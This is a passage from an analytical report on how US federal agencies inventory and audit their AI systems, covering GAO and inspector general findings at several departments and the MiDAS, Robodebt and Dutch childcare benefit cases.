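Agencies can report much less about common commercial tools. OMB lists 20 ordinary uses, including drafting documents, writing code, summarizing long reports and managing cybersecurity controls. Unless a use is high-impact, an agency can just certify that it uses AI for that purpose. The US International Trade Commission (USITC), a small trade agency, found that it had no AI to report beyond these common uses. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) has one line for each, with the product's name and a rough number of users. An auditor can learn from it that up to 100 people draft documents with Microsoft 365 Copilot, but not whether those documents are press releases or legal findings.

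### What agencies can leave out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not submit inventories. Other agencies can omit AI in national security systems and AI used in basic or applied research. The research exemption does not apply if the researchers are building a tool for the agency, if the AI already influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has agreed to move it into operations. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) adds that the inventories do not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative.

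GAO can still audit the Defense Department, but it starts with less information. In 2022, GAO found that the department had no high-level plan for fixing the limitations of its AI inventory (GAO, 2023). The department agreed with GAO's recommendations but had not fully carried them out by November 2023.

Agencies can also report a use case to OMB but keep it off the public list, for example under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. OMB forbids them from doing this to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment. Of the 126 active use cases in the IRS's internal inventory in June 2025, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. GAO's auditors examined all 126. Their access to records gives them a considerable advantage over journalists, researchers and the people affected, whose complaints are supposed to alert overseers to problems.

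### What GAO found in the early inventories

GAO's first broad check of the inventories, published in December 2023, covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported a total of 1,241 current and planned use cases for fiscal year 2022. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration reported none. NASA and the Commerce Department accounted for more than half of the total. Agencies cleared 888 use cases for publication and either withheld the other 353 or did not say whether the public could see them.

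Only five of the 20 agencies supplied comprehensive information for every use case they reported: the Education and Justice departments, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management and the Social Security Administration. Together, these five had 19 use cases. The other 15 agencies, which reported nearly all the use cases, had incomplete or inaccurate data. GAO found several kinds of error, and some agencies made more than one kind.

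| Problem | Agencies | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | Examples include the stage of development and the office responsible |
| Stage of development not among the permitted answers | 9 | Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" |
| Research that agencies should have excluded | 9 | 277 entries |
| Tools that were not AI | 2 | The State Department later removed 15 entries |
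| Duplicate entries | 4 | Eight entries had matching names and summaries |

Gaps in the data on stage of development would have caused auditors the most trouble. Agencies described 228 use cases as in production and 516 as planned. They gave no stage for another 346, and for 151 they gave an answer that was not one of the form's options. An auditor who wanted to examine AI already in use would have had 228 clear candidates and up to 497 more to ask about.

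Agencies blamed staff mistakes and different readings of the instructions. Officials at Veterans Affairs said that none of the permitted answers fit their systems and that the form had no "other" option. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories.

None of the errors GAO listed was a missing system. The Justice Department was one of the five agencies with comprehensive information, but it had reported only four use cases, compared with 240 in its 2024 inventory. Much of that increase may be new AI, but comprehensive information about four systems could not show whether the department had listed everything it used.

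In 2024, GAO examined the two cybersecurity uses that the Department of Homeland Security had listed in its AI inventory. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is 'not accurate'* reports that one of them, Automated Scoring and Feedback, was not AI. The department had reviewed its inventory but did not check whether the entries were AI. Two entries are far too few to estimate an error rate, although the lack of a check affected the whole inventory. Still, listing a tool by mistake mostly wastes an auditor's time, which is less serious than omitting a system that might then never be audited.

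### Systems missing from the inventory

GAO spent nearly two years examining AI at the IRS for a report published in March 2026 and found systems missing from the inventory. In addition to using the inventory, the auditors searched other documents for AI that it might have left out and interviewed the officials responsible.

As of June 2025, the IRS's AI inventory did not include several contractor-supplied tools that its Criminal Investigation unit had for gathering online information to help build criminal cases. Officials said they found OMB's 2024 instructions on commercial tools unclear and might also have left tools out to avoid revealing them to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven use cases. OMB presumes that several kinds of law enforcement AI are high-impact, so the missing tools may have included some that most needed safeguards.

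GAO had already found that the IRS's list of AI use cases left out AI used by ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. Other agencies could easily make the same omission, because an agency cannot report AI that its vendor has not told it about. About 80% of the use cases the IRS did list involved a contractor to some degree, and an official said the agency had not checked thousands of contract documents for AI. A keyword search would miss some of it, since contracts tend to describe the results an agency wants rather than the technology used. An official who had tried such searches still thought they were feasible.

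The IRS also listed many systems late. It had started work on 43 of its use cases before it published its first inventory in August 2022, but did not add them even to its internal list until 2023 or later. It began developing a tool to identify possible insider threats in November 2022 and listed it in June 2025, so an auditor who relied on the inventory could have missed the tool for more than two and a half years. Officials said some delays occurred because the reporting rules kept changing and took time to explain to staff.

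Even when the IRS listed a system, the entry was often poor. GAO found that 62 entries had at least one problem. More than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit to the agency, and nearly 10% lacked a status or stage of development. Staff cuts made these problems harder to fix. The inventory team lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025, suspended its quality reviews, and began accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and an office. Officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. That is a sensible choice for a team that small, but it left GAO to find errors that the agency's own staff might have caught.

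The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory for 2021 through 2024. GAO (2026) reported in May that SBA officials believed they had no AI to report for 2021 through 2023. But the agency had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to assess fraud risk in pandemic loans, and the tool could automatically clear loan-forgiveness applications that it rated low-risk. The officials missed it because they asked about AI only within the office of the chief information officer. GAO's 2023 review repeated the agency's mistake and recorded no AI use cases at SBA.

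In 2024, SBA drew up an internal list of 21 use cases and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but did not. Officials could not tell GAO why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* notes that SBA's chief information officer changed several times in early 2025. SBA published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, about six weeks late, with seven use cases in early development. By then it had stopped using the pandemic loan tool.

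Congress already requires SBA by law to publish its AI inventory. SBA agreed with GAO's recommendation to write procedures for the inventory, and a House bill, the *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (2026), would require the agency to carry out that recommendation.

GAO found the missing systems, so an incomplete inventory does not always stop auditors. The pandemic loan tool also came up in a March 2025 GAO audit of how SBA handled likely fraud, which suggests auditors can come across unlisted AI while examining an ordinary program. But GAO took almost two years to review the IRS, which is only one bureau of one department. It could not do the same across the whole government every year without a much larger staff.

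### How many use cases are there now?

OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 AI use cases. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, with 447, followed by NASA with 425, Veterans Affairs with 367, the Energy Department with 340 and the Justice Department with 314. Far fewer are in use. About 9% had been retired, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of the use cases with a known stage were still pilots or not yet deployed.

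Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the growth in use cases since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings puts it at 69%, because they use the same 2025 total but different versions of the 2024 total. On December 17, 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) had 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies. Four more agencies filed late: Justice with 240 use cases, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. By January 23, 2025, OMB had added these 376 entries, for a total of 2,133.

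3,611 ÷ 1,757 = 2.055, an increase of about 105%

3,611 ÷ 2,133 = 1.69, an increase of 69%

The lower figure is the better one, because the higher one counts everything that the four late agencies reported in 2025 as new.

Even 69% overstates the growth in AI use. NASA reported 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that no major change in its strategy or use of AI explained the increase. NASA had started including research and development it had not previously reported. Without NASA, the government's total rose by 51%.

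NASA's numbers had already moved sharply in the other direction. GAO reported in 2025 that NASA and the Energy Department attributed their 2024 declines to that year's instructions, which defined research more clearly. The 2022 figures below come from GAO's 2023 review, and the 2023 and 2024 figures come from its later count.

| Inventory year | NASA | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 390 | 117 |
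| 2023 | 33 | 178 |
| 2024 | 18 | 79 |
| 2025 | 425 | 340 |

No one could tell from these figures whether NASA used more AI in 2024 than in 2022. An auditor who chose agencies by inventory size would have ranked NASA first in 2022, around the middle in 2024 and near the top in 2025.

The totals also depend on what an agency treats as one use case. The IRS built an AI tool to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other parts of the agency later used it to select returns for risk-based audits. The IRS listed all three uses as one entry because they had a similar goal. GAO thought they should be separate, since each affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. Separate entries would be more useful to auditors, because a tool that is safe for research can do harm when an agency uses it to decide whom to audit.

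### What an auditor can learn from an entry

Suppose the housing agency reports its fraud-scoring model fully and honestly. An auditor would learn from the entry what the model is for, who sold it, when it went live, what data the vendor trained it on, and whether the agency considers it high-impact. If the agency does, the entry would also state whether it tested the model, and the auditor could ask for the results. If an agency claimed to have tested a model but had no results, the false answer would be a finding. If it left the answer blank, the auditor would have a good reason to look at that system first.

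The entry would not show that 90 of 300 held applications came from eligible families. OMB does not ask for error rates, costs or the number of people affected, so large systems are hard to tell from small ones. The IRS's voice bots and chatbots for taxpayers handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, but the inventory entry for each is about as long as the entry for a tool that a few employees use.

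Systems are also hard to follow from one year to the next. OMB requires an identification number for each use case, but agencies may remove the numbers from their public inventories, and some do. Brookings used agency and use case names to compare the 2024 and 2025 inventories and could match just over 1,000 entries, about half of the 2024 total. The FBI listed its use of Amazon Rekognition, an image analysis service, in 2023, but FedScoop found no such entry in the Justice Department's 2024 inventory. The inventories don't show whether the FBI stopped using it. GAO could ask for the FBI's records, but someone would first have to notice that the entry was gone.

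Annual reporting also causes delays. If the housing agency began buying its model in February 2026 and put it into use in April, the model might not appear in an inventory until early 2027. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists during the year but generally does not require it.

The inventories can help auditors decide where to look, especially in large civilian agencies that take the reporting seriously. But they are too incomplete for a random sample drawn from them to represent federal AI as a whole. The missing systems are probably not typical, because an office that does not know it has to report its AI may well not know about the testing requirements.

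### The inventory is an upfront requirement

Agencies have to report AI while they are still developing or buying it, so the inventory is an upfront requirement, though a light one, because no one has to approve the system and the agency does not have to prove that it is safe. A government could abolish mandatory testing and keep the inventory, which would be much cheaper than licensing. If it abolished both, auditors would have to build their own list from contracts, interviews and complaints before they could choose what to examine. A government that relied on audits would therefore do much better to keep at least the inventory.

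The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to publish AI inventories for only five years, which GAO reads as lasting through 2027. Executive Order 13960 also requires inventories, as does OMB guidance, which has no end date. But unless Congress extends the Act's requirement, an administration could end the inventories from 2028 by withdrawing the order and the guidance. Without an extension, GAO also could no longer cite the Act against an agency that published no inventory, as it did with SBA.

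## What have auditors found in federal AI, with and without binding rules?

Once auditors have found an AI system, they need a standard to judge it by. They have examined federal AI under binding rules and under voluntary principles, and in one case under a binding rule that the agency thought did not apply. These audits are only roughly comparable, because the agencies and their systems differ as well as the rules.

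### A clear rule at the Agriculture Department

Since 2014, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has required every IT system, including contractors' systems and cloud services, to have an authorization to operate (ATO) before it goes into use. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (May 2026) found that 73 of the 82 operational AI use cases in the department's 2024 inventory had gone into operation without an ATO. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in the department's security database.

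The inspectors could establish most of this by comparing a list of use cases with a database of authorizations, without running a model or agreeing with the department on how much risk was acceptable.

They also checked whether USDA had met the deadlines in M-25-21.

| Requirement in M-25-21 | Deadline | Did USDA comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a Chief AI Officer | June 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Develop a compliance plan | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
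| Publish an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI use case inventory | Every year | Yes |
| Update internal policies to cover AI | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Write a policy on generative AI | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI | April 3, 2026 | No |

USDA met the requirements that outsiders could easily check and missed those that involved changing how the department worked. Seven requirements are too few to prove a pattern, but an agency short of time might well set its priorities this way.

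The inspectors then picked eight use cases whose descriptions suggested significant effects on people's rights, health, safety or access to services. The office of the chief information officer had not carried out or documented the required reviews of whether these uses were high-impact. Because the inspectors chose the eight deliberately, the result does not show how common the problem was across the department. It also does not show that all eight were high-impact.

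The missing ATOs meant that safeguards were absent, whereas the undocumented reviews may have been done but not recorded. The inspectors reported no breach or harmful output. They blamed the department for putting the AI rollout ahead of security and governance.

This case partly supports both sides of the argument over upfront rules. The ATO rule was more than ten years old, yet almost nine in ten operational AI use cases had started without an ATO, so an upfront requirement that nobody enforces may protect very little. An outside inspection was needed to expose the problem. But without the rule, the inspectors would have had to make a separate argument for a security review of each of many very different systems.

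USDA agreed with all four recommendations. It promised an AI checklist for IT purchases by June 30, 2026, an impact assessment for every use case by September 30, and new policies and a process for security reviews by December 31. None of the recommendations called for switching off the unauthorized systems in the meantime.

### A disputed rule at Veterans Affairs

Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can use patient information in two general-purpose chat tools: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians use them to draft medical notes and summarize records. VA did not label either tool high-impact, so it did not have to apply the minimum risk management practices to them.

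VA did apply that label to Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. VA therefore had to test the scribe before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its users.

VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published in June, examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues through an internal app. It classified 79 as clinical, of which 56 were for writing notes, 17 for summaries, and six for other purposes. Many clinicians were evidently using the chat tools for much the same job as the scribe. But staff chose which prompts to share, so the sample cannot show how often clinicians used the tools, and VA had no way to measure this.

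VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and stressed that each user was responsible for the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine points to existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that may be wrong. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues, which found a hallucination rate of 1.5%. The researchers rated 44% of those hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care if left uncorrected. The AI also omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. The study shows that the risk is real, but it did not test VA's tools.

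Both VA and the inspectors could find support in M-25-21. The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and one VA leader took this to mean agencies should "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." The inspectors relied on the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI, which includes AI that is a principal basis for decisions significantly affecting health. VA could answer that a draft note is not a principal basis for such decisions if a doctor checks it.

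The inspectors made a similar argument about their own use of AI. They had used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review, and said this was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. They may be right in their own case, since an error in a doctor's note can do more harm than one in an inspector's.

The dispute seems to have weakened the recommendation at VA. Inspectors there called the risk management insufficient but recommended only that the department evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chat tools. At USDA, by contrast, inspectors told officials to put the required reviews in place.

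The inspectors found safeguards missing from tools already in use, but no harmful output. They searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and the medical records did not show which notes AI had drafted. The official in charge of AI at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that staff might report an incident involving AI under what happened to the patient, without mentioning the tool.

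### What changed after the early warning

VA OIG published *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short memorandum, on January 15, five months before the final report. The inspectors warned that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the department's hospitals and clinics, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials who introduced the chat tools had not coordinated with the patient safety center.

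VA responded quickly to some of this. It gave the center a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and it made plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to report AI-related incidents. The center had asked for an AI category in 2025 without getting a decision, so the memorandum probably helped advance an idea that VA's own staff already had.

These steps are good evidence for after-the-fact auditing, because the inspectors got them without having to prove that VA had broken a rule. But VA's target for completing the three final recommendations is April 2027, 15 months after the warning. It accepted the first in principle and the other two in full. Its plans include pre-deployment testing and impact assessments for general-purpose tools in clinical use, largely the safeguards that the high-impact label would have required from the start.

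Neither chat tool could search the web when the inspectors examined them, but VHA later reported enabling web search in Copilot Chat.

### Principles at the Defense Department

The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets of what the department calls Responsible AI, covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of the program, described the tenets as a memo rather than a department instruction, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

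GAO published that review in October 2026. Its auditors had surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services, about one AI use case each. The use cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results of the survey, which ran from June to August 2025:

- Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not.
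- Four said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while seven said someone would.
- Nine of the ten organizations had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to do so.

Ten use cases cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Officials also answered questions about their own projects, some of them at an early stage. Even so, it is worrying that officials could not say, for three of the ten, whether anyone would watch for errors.

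The inspectors at USDA could check against a binding rule that agencies may not start a system without an ATO. The auditors here had only a memo, so a project team whose requirements ignored its tenets had not broken a rule. GAO's two recommendations reflect this difference, as neither called for a change to any of the ten systems. GAO asked the department to write a charter for the council that coordinates Responsible AI and to address the staffing needs of the office that runs the program.

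Voluntary principles depend heavily on people who can explain and promote them, and the department had few. It authorized ten positions for the program in 2023, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the others during a reorganization. The council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that period. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

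Survey respondents also described practical obstacles. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent said the program's tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force respondent complained that vendors disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. A binding rule would not have solved either problem by itself, though it might have given the Air Force a stronger position in contract talks.

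The standard also changed during GAO's audit. In January 2026, a new department strategy specified that Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," in GAO's words. The national security publication War on the Rocks notes that the same strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any testing requirement not set by statute. A binding department rule is therefore only somewhat harder to set aside than a principle, unless Congress has written it into law.

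The Defense Department agreed with both recommendations. It had carried out neither by October 22, but that was only eight days after the report. The department had more time to act on GAO's earlier request for a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, but as of September 2025 it had provided only a plan from August 2024. In the October report, GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI.

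### Unfinished reviews at Homeland Security

In an audit published in early 2025, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied both federal requirements, such as the duty to report AI use cases, and the department's own strategy and privacy policies. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025), the auditors made 20 recommendations and DHS agreed with them all.

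The main finding was that DHS adopted an AI strategy in 2020 but never wrote a plan to carry it out. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* describes more specific gaps. The department's privacy office had no formal process for choosing which programs to review or for making sure the reviews were finished. An internal check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, including some on generative AI tools. The civil rights office had only a draft framework for assessing the risks of AI. DHS also had limited evidence that its uses of AI met federal requirements, because it had no formal process for checking what its agencies reported.

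Most of this was missing paperwork and unfinished reviews, although the department was already using facial recognition and generative AI. The auditors warned of an increased risk to people's safety and rights, which is weaker than finding that an AI system had harmed someone.

DHS's own testers came closer to measuring harm. They tested eight methods of facial recognition and face capture used by the department's border, airport security and investigative agencies. They found differences in performance between volunteers with lighter and darker skin, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. An auditor could learn that a privacy review was incomplete without discovering such a difference. The results favor testing over reviewing documents, but they don't show that testing has to come before deployment, because these systems were already in use.

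DHS has continued to expand its use of AI in sensitive areas. By January 2026, law enforcement was its leading use of AI, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had three facial recognition services that reduced the time investigators spent searching for images by hand.

In another review, GAO examined privacy protections and the risk of bias in detection and monitoring technology used by three DHS agencies. It recommended that DHS write policies for assessing bias and make sure the agencies put privacy protections in place. DHS agreed. ICE and the Secret Service pointed to steps they had already taken, but GAO judged that those steps did not address its recommendations.

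### Facial recognition, several years later

GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used the technology in criminal investigations, and all 14 used systems owned by someone outside the federal government, such as a company or a state. Only one knew which outside systems its employees were using. GAO recommended that the other 13 track employees' use of these systems and then assess the risks to privacy and accuracy.

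The responses varied a great deal:

| Agency | Tracking of outside systems | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | In place from August 2022 | Provided in June 2025 |
| Marshals Service | In place from October 2022 | Completed |
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | In place from June 2022 | Provided in November 2024 |
| Secret Service | In place from January 2022 | Published in September 2024 |
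| Fish and Wildlife Service | In place from January 2022 | Stopped using the technology |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | Not in place by March 2026 | Not done by March 2026 |
| Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | Not in place by March 2026 | Not done by March 2026 |

Most of these agencies improved, and one avoided the risk by giving up the technology. But the FBI took four years to provide its risk assessments. ATF and DEA were waiting for a final policy that the Justice Department had put on hold. They had not tracked their systems, even though a binding interim policy from December 2023 already required it.

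The Energy Department's intelligence office was delayed for a similar reason. Congress had given it 13 requirements for adopting AI, and DOE OIG, the department's inspector general, found that the office had met one. The office could not meet 11 of the others until the Director of National Intelligence issued guidance. Auditors can report such a delay but can hardly blame the agency for it.

GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven law enforcement agencies that used commercial and nonprofit services to search billions of photos. The six agencies with usable data ran about 60,000 searches while they did not require staff to have any facial recognition training.

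The FBI is the clearest example of how little a voluntary practice can achieve. It had told its AI ethics council and privacy unit that certain staff had to be trained to use one of the services, but it only recommended the training. Of the 196 employees who used the service, ten (about 5%) had completed the training.

This audit led to fairly quick changes. The FBI began requiring training in December 2023, three months after the report. CBP let its two services expire and created a training course for anyone who might later use such a service. In June 2024, ICE set up a process to make sure only trained staff could get an account with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. GAO has closed seven of its ten recommendations as implemented.

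The other three concern privacy requirements, and two of them are at the Justice Department. Those requirements are based partly on statutes, including the Privacy Act, so they are among the strongest standards in any of these audits. The FBI's training gap was much easier to fix, even though no rule had required the training. A binding rule can help auditors prove that something is wrong, but how quickly an agency fixes it may depend more on how hard the work is and whether its leaders want to do it.

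GAO found missing safeguards in systems already in use. It did not establish how many of the 60,000 searches had pointed investigators to the wrong person.

### Do audits reduce the need for upfront checks?

The table below compares the main audits. None of their findings was that a particular AI output had harmed someone.

| Audit | Standard available to the auditors | What was missing | Were the systems in use? |
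|---|---|---|---|
| USDA OIG | Binding department rule and M-25-21 | Safeguards and paperwork | Yes |
| VA OIG | M-25-21, with its coverage in dispute | Safeguards | Yes |
| GAO on the Defense Department | Principles and internal guidance | Safeguards and paperwork | Some were at an early stage |
| DHS inspector general | Federal requirements and the department's own policies | Mostly paperwork and reviews | Yes, in at least some cases |
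| GAO on facial recognition | Privacy requirements and good practice | Safeguards | Yes |

In several of these cases, the audit led to a new upfront check. The USDA inspectors recommended a risk assessment and a decision on an authorization to operate before any AI technology goes onto the department's network. They argued that fixing security and privacy problems after deployment is much harder and more expensive. The Marshals Service responded to GAO by allowing only facial recognition technology that its lawyers and investigators had approved. The US Park Police decided to require a commander's risk assessment and the chief's approval before officers can use an outside system.

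Auditors keep asking for these checks, which suggests that auditing alone is not enough. They seem to see upfront requirements as something their own work depends on, or at least as the natural way to stop a problem from happening again.

However, the checks can cause delays. The FBI's AI ethics council reviews proposed uses of AI, and Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns* reports that pending reviews had been waiting for an average of 170 days in 2024. That would be a long wait for a tool that could help find missing children. An agency that adds approvals without adding staff may encourage people to bypass the process.

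### Can GAO's framework take the place of binding rules?

Where no binding rule applies, auditors can use the AI Accountability Framework, which GAO published in mid-2021. GAO drew on experts from government, industry and nonprofit organizations to develop it (Martin, 2021). The framework is still in use, and GAO (2026) refers to it in the strategy for its own use of AI.

An auditor applying only this framework to the housing agency's fraud-scoring model would start with governance, asking who was responsible for the model and what it was supposed to achieve. On data, the auditor would find that the vendor had used applications from only two cities. On performance and monitoring, the auditor would find that the agency had run no tests and was not tracking errors. A competent auditor could find every important problem here without citing M-25-21.

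GAO used the framework this way in 2024, when it examined AI for cybersecurity at DHS and found that the department had not ensured the reliability of the data used to develop the system. This missing safeguard is important because a model trained on bad data can fail in ways that are hard to notice later.

An auditor can also apply the framework to any AI system, which is an advantage over M-25-21. The inspectors at VA had to argue about whether the chat tools were high-impact. With the framework, an auditor could have checked right away whether anyone was monitoring the tools.

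It imposes no obligation. GAO has described it as something that VA and other agencies "can use" when choosing and setting up AI systems.

Some evidence suggests that agencies skip useful practices when nobody requires them. In a 2026 review of AI purchases, GAO found that four agencies were not prepared to collect lessons learned, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. Officials at all four, including VA and the Defense Department, said their policies did not require it. Collecting lessons is cheap compared with testing a model, and it would benefit the agency itself. If agencies don't do that, they seem unlikely to volunteer for a test that costs millions of dollars and could delay a popular project.

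Neither the framework nor M-25-21 sets an acceptable error rate. Under either standard, an auditor can find that an agency ran no test. But if the agency ran one and 30% of the flagged applications turned out to be legitimate, the auditor would have to argue that 30% was too many. Binding rules help most when compliance is a yes-or-no question, as with USDA's ATOs.

### Is a missing safeguard really a failure?

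A skeptic could object that these auditors found very little harm. USDA's 73 use cases may have been running safely, clinicians may have caught every error in their draft notes, and untrained FBI employees may compare faces well. If so, the auditors mainly showed that agencies had not completed required paperwork, and by counting each violation as a problem, they made the rules look more valuable than they are.

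The objection is partly right, because the number of violations is a poor measure of how dangerous an agency's AI is. A count of 73 missing ATOs gives equal weight to a tool that suggests email subject lines and one that handles farmers' financial records, though the second is obviously more dangerous.

But the absence of visible harm is weak evidence that skipping the assessments was safe. Suppose each of the 73 use cases had a 2% chance of a serious security failure in a given year, and a proper assessment would have cut that to 1%. USDA could then expect about 1.5 failures a year without assessments (73 × 2%), compared with 0.7 with them. Even without assessments, an inspector would typically find no serious failure that year in more than 70 of the 73 use cases, although the risk in each was double what it would have been with an assessment.

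Auditors sometimes find that harm has already occurred. In 2020, the DHS inspector general reported on a data breach in CBP's test of facial recognition at a Texas border crossing. Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020) says a subcontractor's employee used an unencrypted USB drive to copy travelers' images to the company's own network. CBP had failed to protect about 184,000 images. At least 19 later appeared on the dark web, and the inspector general's report could not undo the leak. The breach was a data security failure, not an AI error, so it is most relevant to missing ATOs.

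A missing safeguard can also hide harm. VA's inspectors found no reports of AI errors in a reporting system that had no category for them. Because the housing agency in the earlier example was not tracking errors, it did not know it was holding up eligible families. In such cases, it makes little sense to demand proof of harm before requiring monitoring, since the monitoring would supply that proof.

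These audits show whether agencies followed the rules but not whether doing so made the AI safer, so the skeptic still has a good point. VA would be a good place to study this, because clinicians there drafted notes with both the scribe, which VA tested, and the chat tools, to which it did not apply the same safeguards. Researchers could compare error rates in a sample of notes from each, but VA would first have to start marking which notes AI had drafted.

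## Did auditors catch the automated systems that harmed the public?

Auditors of federal AI found many missing safeguards but little proof of harm. Another way to judge auditing is to ask who noticed the automated systems that did harm people, and how soon. Three cases are well documented. In Michigan, the MiDAS system wrongly accused unemployed workers of fraud. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients who often did not owe it. In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated parents on childcare benefits as cheats. All three governments, like the housing agency in the earlier example, were looking for fraud or overpayments.

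### How each system made its mistakes

Michigan introduced MiDAS in October 2013, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). It used fixed rules to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. When a worker's claim did not match an employer's records, MiDAS sent the worker questions, and it could record fraud if no answer came. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a union newsletter, says the computer made these accusations without human oversight. MiDAS sent them to obscure online accounts, often six months or more later, when someone who had since found a job could easily miss them.

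Robodebt also ran on fixed rules. It compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, Australia's welfare service, with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office usually had only a yearly total. If a recipient did not supply fortnightly figures, the system spread the total evenly over the period of employment.

Suppose a casual worker has the same employer all year. He earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and gets no shifts in the other 13. He claims benefits only for the fortnights without work, and receives A$500 for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

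| In each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$500 (A$13,000 ÷ 26) |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$300 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$200 |

The system would bill him A$2,600 (13 × A$200) and could add a 10% recovery fee, although he owed nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with a steady wage and can work in a recipient's favor, but it fails for people with irregular work, which is common among those claiming unemployment benefits.

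*Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes a security guard with a similar work pattern whose bill for A$3,777 fell to zero after he gave details of his income. Glenn was Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about federal agencies. Centrelink had used averaging for decades, but its guidelines allowed it only after staff had tried every other way to find out what a person had earned. Staff investigated about 20,000 cases a year and could order employers to hand over payroll records. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, stopped asking employers and planned about 783,000 interventions in a year. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left six years earlier.

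Of the three, only the Dutch system used machine learning. The tax office used a model to score benefit claims for risk and help choose which ones staff would examine. Officials treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). But people made the decisions that followed, under rules so strict that a small mistake could cost a family its whole allowance for the year. The Associated Press quotes a parliamentary finding that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation. The tax office ordered parents to repay tens of thousands of euros and denied them debt relief, according to DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020).

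The three cases followed roughly the same sequence:

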